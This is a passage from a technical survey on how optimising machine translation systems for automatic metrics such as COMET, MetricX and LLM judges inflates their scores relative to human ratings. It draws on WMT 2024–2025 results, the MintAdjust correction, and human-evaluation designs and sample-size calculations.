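These results also show that a shared name is an imperfect guide to which metrics behave alike. Filtering with XCOMET raised the CometKiwi score by only 0.8 points, from 67.8 to 68.5, although the two come from the same line of metrics. Filtering with MetricX raised it to 72.1. Better training data could explain that larger gain, but so could a preference that MetricX and CometKiwi share.

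For the stronger form of optimisation, the researchers used MBR to select among 20 candidates from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2. These are the scores for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Selected by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.5 | 44.0 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 1.42 |
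| BLEU | 43.0 | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 86.8 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 1.29 |

Selecting with either COMET or BLEURT improved CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores, but selecting with one did not improve the other's score. In the experiment's other language directions, it did. MetricX scores don't distinguish the two selections, and the table has no human ratings, so it is unclear which selection is better.

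LLM judges behaved similarly. For Chinese-to-English translation, the researchers selected outputs with Prometheus 2, a general-purpose judge, and with InstructScore, which explains the errors it finds in a translation. Selecting with Prometheus 2 raised its score from 3.54 to 4.06, and selecting with InstructScore raised its score from −6.07 to −4.86. Each judge also scored the other's selections slightly higher than greedy decoding. COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 with Prometheus 2 and to 81.0 with InstructScore, but selecting with COMET raised both judges' scores.

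To compare the metrics on single sentences, the researchers first used an improvement that did not come from optimising a metric, the step from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model to the 70-billion-parameter one, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. After selection with COMET, they still agreed for about 63%, but for another 33% the COMET score improved and the chrF score did not. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points, a gain that would normally mean people prefer the new system about 95% of the time.

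COMET and chrF already disagreed on up to 30% of sentences without selection, so this result doesn't mean that selection made a third of the scores false. The larger change is that nearly all the disagreements after selection favour COMET. Some of those sentences may be good paraphrases that chrF undervalues. The stronger evidence comes from WMT 2024, where the researchers compared COMET with human scores for the 70-billion-parameter Tower model using MBR and found the same kind of shift. Selection with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less than selection with COMET did.

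### Correcting an inflated score

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* proposes MintAdjust, a correction that keeps the inflated metric but replaces its scores with predictions based on other metrics. MintAdjust first learns how COMET relates to the other metrics on ordinary translations, meaning ones that no metric has selected. In the main test, it used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, to predict COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. For each selected translation, it predicts the COMET score that an ordinary translation with the same four scores would get. If COMET gives a translation 88 but ordinary translations with similar scores on the other metrics get about 86, the adjusted score is about 86. The method needs no human ratings.

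The test used Tower's entry to WMT 2024, which selected its translations with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons between Tower and other systems. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Scorer | All systems | Three strong systems |
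|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| Average of the other metrics, sentence by sentence | 0.819 | 0.676 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Tower's translations had been chosen using COMET, but no other metric ranked Tower more accurately than COMET did, so replacing the optimised metric with a held-out one gained nothing here. chrF was the least related to COMET and ranked Tower least accurately, so a metric's independence from the optimised one doesn't help if the metric isn't accurate enough.

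MintAdjust barely improved on COMET, scoring 0.8278 over all systems to COMET's 0.8277 before rounding. Its lead of 0.007 against the strong systems comes from only 32 comparisons. A version that learned from every other system's translations and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866. It was the best of 18 versions scored on the same data, so some of its lead is probably luck.

In a comparison of rewards, the starting model's translations could supply the ordinary examples that MintAdjust needs. The developer would have to fit a separate correction for each metric used as a reward. But the correction relies on the remaining metrics, so if training has inflated those too, its prediction will be too high. The MintAdjust paper leaves preference training to future work, so how well the method works for trained policies is unknown.

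### Wrong numbers, wrong names and short translations

Selecting translations with a metric can also expose weaknesses, such as COMET's tolerance of wrong names and numbers, before anyone trains on the metric. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) measured this weakness in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* by selecting among 100 sampled translations per source, between German and English. In one example, the source and reference said a musician left a band in 1970. The translation selected with chrF++ kept that year, but the one selected with COMET changed it to 1980.

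They then used a program to check all the numbers in the selected translations and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. After selection with BLEU, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++, 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version, which was trained on MQM ratings. Optimising the newer version of COMET therefore carried a greater risk of wrong numbers, even though it was trained on more detailed ratings.

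MBR itself might have caused these errors, because the candidates that served as references also contained wrong numbers. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to good translations and scored them against two human references. Changing a noun lowered the score of the 2020 COMET by 0.36 on average, changing a person's name by 0.12 and changing a number by only 0.07. Using human references made COMET more sensitive to all three changes, but it was still least sensitive to numbers. BLEU and chrF were more sensitive to numbers and names than to other nouns, so lexical metrics can be useful as held-out checks even where they judge overall quality poorly.

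A test in the 2021 WMT evaluation had not revealed the problem, since COMET mostly preferred a correct translation to a copy with swapped numbers. The two translations in that test were otherwise identical. During selection or training, a translation with the wrong year is compared with others that have clumsy wording or a missing clause, and it can score higher if the metric penalises those faults more. Retraining COMET with about 61,000 altered examples raised the German-to-English score for matching numbers from 90.3 to 92.7, still below the 95.9 of beam search.

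*Penalizing Length* (2025) found length bias in a more recent metric, MetricX-24. The version with access to a reference was less biased than the reference-free version, but the bias remained. To separate length from quality, the researchers had two professional annotators per language pair compare versions of the same translation, and kept only the 1,759 pairs that both annotators considered equally good. If training on the reference-free version teaches a policy to write shorter translations, the reference-based version may also score them highly, so the developer still needs the length check.

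### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

The 2025 translation task shows how current metrics can be wrong together. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five scorers for most language pairs: CometKiwi-XL, XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24, and the LLM judge GEMBA, run once on GPT-4.1 and once on Command A. The paper warned that some teams had optimised their systems for these metrics, and that some had used GEMBA as a reward.

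Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, where the organisers distrusted the neural metrics and used only chrF++. But Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that it scored considerably below the top systems in the human evaluation, where Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 language pairs. They list this as evidence that automatic scores are biased.

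The separate scores give more warning than the combined ranking.

| Direction | System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | GEMBA, Command A | GEMBA, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | 5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 |
| English to Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | 6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
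| English to Egyptian Arabic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both judges ranked Gemini higher, in one case by only 0.1 points. Optimisation for trained metrics would produce this pattern, but other differences between the two systems could also contribute, so the ranking can't show how much of the gap is due to interference. The organisers gave each scorer equal weight, so three metrics that learned from similar human ratings could outweigh the two judges. For Egyptian Arabic, Gemini came eighth in the combined ranking even though GPT-4.1 gave it the highest score.

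## Human evaluation of the trained systems

Human raters were needed to settle whether Shy-hunyuan-MT or Gemini 2.5 Pro translated better at WMT 2025. In a reward-by-metric table, human ratings likewise help the developer decide which metrics to trust, and they can reveal an error that all the metrics share. Because human ratings are expensive, developers usually collect them only for the starting model and a few finalists.

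### MQM, ESA and side-by-side preference

| Design | The rater's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | Mark each error with its category and severity | A weighted error count, where lower is better |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Mark each error as minor or major, then score the whole passage | A score from 0 to 100 |
| Side-by-side preference | Pick the better of two translations | The share of comparisons that each system wins |

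The usual MQM weights come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. A minor punctuation error counts for 0.1 points, and a passage too garbled for the rater to pick out individual errors counts for 25.

ESA is cheaper because it omits the error categories. WMT used it for 14 of the 16 language pairs in its 2025 human evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues expect it to be more reliable than asking for a score alone, because raters choose the score just after marking the errors. A preference test is even simpler, but it counts a win the same whether the losing translation has the wrong year or a clumsy phrase.

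MQM is best suited to choosing between rewards because its error categories show how each reward changes the translations. For instance, using MetricX to select among Gemini's outputs reduced style errors but increased accuracy errors, which a single overall score could have hidden.

A faster option is to show raters several translations at once and have them mark the errors in each and score it. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional translators on English–Japanese output from nine systems and a human. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by marking less thoroughly.

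The number of translations shown at once also affected the ranking. The human translation came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered the others' scores by about half a point on average. This matters little if the same candidates always appear together, and three columns are enough to show the starting model alongside two finalists.

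### One rater for each source

Whichever design the developer chooses, one rater should score all the candidates for a given source. A rating is roughly

score = quality of the translation + effect of the source + strictness of the rater + noise

If the same person scores two policies' translations of the same source, subtracting one score from the other removes the middle two terms.

Raters can differ widely in strictness. Freitag and colleagues hired six professional raters for Chinese to English, and their average error scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. The eight machine systems they rated differed by only 0.82 points, from 5.03 to 5.85. Some of the gap between raters may come from the documents they received, but if different people had rated each system, differences in strictness alone could have reversed the ranking.

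Raters also differ in what they object to. One English–German rater often marked awkward style and another rarely did, so a single rater's taste could favour the same policy on every source. The developer can reduce this risk by dividing the sources among several raters and having each rater score every candidate for their sources. Hiding the systems' names and shuffling their order prevents raters from favouring a system they recognise.

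### Professional translators and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues also showed how much the choice of raters can affect rankings. They had professional translators re-rate leading systems from WMT 2020, together with human translations. The professionals ranked one English-to-German human translation, a deliberate paraphrase, third of ten, above every machine system. WMT's original raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked it last.

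For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a reference. Their ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the professionals' MQM ranking. When professionals rated translations from 0 to 6 instead of marking errors, their ranking was nearly the same as with MQM, so expertise seems to have mattered more than the rating method.

The researchers suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. A reward that teaches freer wording could therefore lower untrained raters' scores even if it improves the translations. Most of the automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own ratings did, so a held-out metric can be better evidence than a poor human evaluation. The systems are from 2020, and the large gap the professionals found between human and machine translation has since closed in many languages.

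Raters need to see the surrounding text as well. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters who see isolated sentences cannot detect errors that appear only in context, such as a term that changes halfway through a document.

### How many translations to rate

The number of ratings determines how small a difference the developer can detect. As an illustration, suppose raters score two policies on the same 400 passages, and the differences between the paired scores have a standard deviation of 4 MQM points. The standard error of the average difference is 4/√400 = 0.2. The smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is then

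(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 = 0.56 points

Halving the smallest detectable difference from 0.56 to 0.28 points would take 1,600 passages instead of 400. If the ratings were unpaired, with each policy translating a different set of 400 passages, and each policy's scores had a standard deviation of 5, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.99 points.

The calculation assumes that the passages are independent, but neighbouring passages often share a topic and its difficulties. If the 400 passages came from 100 documents of four passages each, and the differences within a document had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much information as 250 independent passages, and the detectable difference would rise to about 0.71. In simulations with a fixed budget of 900 ratings, Freitag and colleagues ranked systems more accurately by rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents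 than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents. They estimated that ranking their ten systems reliably would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

Rare errors need a separate calculation. Suppose raters find no catastrophic translation among 400 randomly chosen outputs. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^400, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. A rate that high is therefore still plausible, and would mean about 7,500 catastrophic translations per million.

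Rare catastrophic errors would barely change the average score. At 25 points each, errors in 0.75% of outputs add only 0.19 points, well below the 0.56 that this evaluation could detect. Lowering the upper limit on the rate of catastrophic errors to 0.1% would require about 3,000 outputs without one, so automatic checks on a much larger sample are a better way to look for failures that a program can recognise.

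### TranslateGemma

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* includes a human evaluation of TranslateGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3 and trained on several rewards at once. Professional translators marked MQM errors in translations of literary, news and social media texts from WMT 2025, and the same rater scored every system's version of a document. Lower scores are better.

| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B |
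|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

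Training improved the larger model in seven of the ten language pairs, made almost no difference for the two into German, and made Japanese to English clearly worse. In a separate test on WMT24++, scores on MetricX, one of the rewards, had improved for all 55 language pairs. The English to German score fell from 1.63 to 1.19 (lower is better).

Google traced the Japanese-to-English loss to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Neural metrics are known to penalize wrong names too lightly, so the reward may have caused the loss. But Google had fine-tuned the model on synthetic translations before training it with the reward, and the human evaluation did not include the model from between these two stages, so either stage could have caused the loss.

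People and metrics disagreed more about the 12-billion-parameter model. It scored better than the untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX (3.60 to 4.04) and COMET-22 (83.5 to 83.1), but raters found more errors in its translations in seven of the ten language pairs and fewer in only two. COMET-22 was not one of the rewards, so this may be another case of a held-out metric overrating an optimised policy. However, the human and automatic evaluations used different texts and languages, and WMT's 2025 texts may have been harder for a small model.

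### Seed-X

ByteDance chose not to use metrics as rewards for Seed-X, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, because metrics miss subtle points of language and context, according to *Seed-X* (2025). The main reward was a preference classifier trained on about 20,000 human comparisons in widely used languages. Where no comparisons were available, the policy translated a text into another language and back, and the reward was the similarity between the result and the original. The policy could score highly on this second reward by copying the source, so the reward needs a check that the translation is in the target language.

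After training with PPO, the average BLEURT score rose from 75.0 to 76.3 and the average XCOMET score from 89.1 to 90.8. Both metrics were held out, so these gains are better evidence of improved translation than a rise in the reward would be.

ByteDance then had language experts score translations of idioms, slang, classical literature and other difficult material from 0 to 4, focusing on points that annotators had marked as likely to cause errors. Seed-X came first for translation from English into seven languages, ahead of much larger models, and second for translation from Chinese. Google Translate had almost the same average BLEURT score as Seed-X and was less than a point behind on XCOMET, but the experts rated it relatively poorly.

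ByteDance takes this as support for its decision to avoid metrics as rewards. The result shows that metrics missed differences that people noticed, although the metric scores came from easier texts. It is weak evidence about which reward trains a better policy, because Google Translate differs from Seed-X in far more than its reward, and Google has not disclosed how it trained the system. A fairer test would train a copy of Seed-X with COMET as the reward and have the same experts rate translations from both models.

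### Systems that ranked higher with metrics than with people

Shy-hunyuan-MT probably scored well in the 2025 WMT automatic ranking because it was trained to maximise similar metrics. According to the findings paper by Kocmi and colleagues, its developers used GRPO with XCOMET-XXL and the GEMBA prompt, run on DeepSeek-V3, as the reward. The organisers' automatic ranking, which used a smaller XCOMET and the same family of prompts on other models, placed the system first in all five directions below.

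| Direction | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best machine system, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Ranks are given as ranges where the differences between neighbouring systems were not significant. Other systems also fell in the human ranking, including some that had used metrics in training or to select their output.

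These results suggest that the metrics overstated the system's quality. They are not evidence that training on the metrics made it worse, since nobody rated the model from before reward training. Despite its small size, Shy-hunyuan-MT was joint first for Italian and Korean, and it was the best in ten language pairs among the systems that followed the organisers' restrictions.

The Egyptian Arabic result is a much more serious failure. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead, which probably explains the score of 3.2. GPT-4.1 gave the system 75.0 with the GEMBA prompt, even though that prompt names the target language.

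WMT also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate, usually 18 per language pair, so human raters might never have seen a system that the metrics badly underrated. A developer who picks finalists by held-out scores alone can miss a good reward in the same way. Including one lower-ranked policy, preferably one whose rank varies across metrics, would reduce this risk somewhat.

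*Hy-MT3* cites the 2026 task's findings, subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". The subtitle suggests that WMT has since moved to rating several translations together.

### Human comparisons of different rewards

Released systems can't show which reward produces the translations people prefer, because they differ in their starting models, data and training methods. The experiments that kept these the same relied mostly on automatic scores, including Yan and colleagues' comparison of six metrics, Yang and colleagues' comparison of five rewards, and Ramos and colleagues' comparison of BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE. In other studies, people rated the trained policies, but these studies compared either different forms of an xCOMET reward or the finished WALAR policy with its starting model.

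Shu and colleagues came closer in 2021. Their raters compared policies trained on two different rewards with the same starting model, but on only about 50 sentences per language. If MQM differences varied as much as in the illustration above, 50 pairs would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 points or more, a threshold as large as most of the gains TranslateGemma achieved.

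### Limits of human judgement

Even professional raters often disagree. For each language in the 2025 WMT evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues had every annotator score one shared set of translations. The correlation between annotators' scores was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese, where about 40 people took part. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had only three annotators. High agreement may only mean that raters followed the same simple rule, such as giving almost no credit for standard Arabic.

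Raters can also miss the same errors. Fluent translations with the wrong meaning are a particular risk, because nothing in the translation looks wrong. English–Ukrainian annotators spent 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 words a minute, including the time to read the translation and mark errors. That leaves little time to check meaning, yet their scores had a correlation of 0.64. The developer can measure how careful raters are by changing a name, number or negation in some good translations and counting how many changes the raters mark.

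A researcher with translation experience re-examined WMT's English-to-Serbian ratings and found more obvious mistakes. Annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and flagged correct passages as errors. Some had also penalised text in the Latin script heavily, while others had hardly penalised it at all.

Marking only errors leaves especially good writing unrecorded. In a new evaluation of 40 Serbian documents, the same researcher also marked passages that were exceptionally idiomatic. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had the most, covering 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation. It also had many grammatical errors, so whether its style makes up for them depends on the reader. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that MQM and ESA both lean strongly towards accuracy and that different rating methods rank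 the same systems differently. For literary translation, a developer might collect a separate rating of style.

Languages with few qualified raters are the hardest to evaluate. At WMT 2025, even English to Czech and Czech to German had only one annotator each, so agreement between annotators couldn't be measured. English to Maasai had four, but their scores correlated at only 0.17. They gave the human translation 9.6 out of 100 and the best machine translation 9.8. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the translations were almost all useless or the raters were applying the scale badly. Before paying for a full evaluation in such a language, the developer should check that raters consistently score a trusted human translation well above a deliberately damaged copy.
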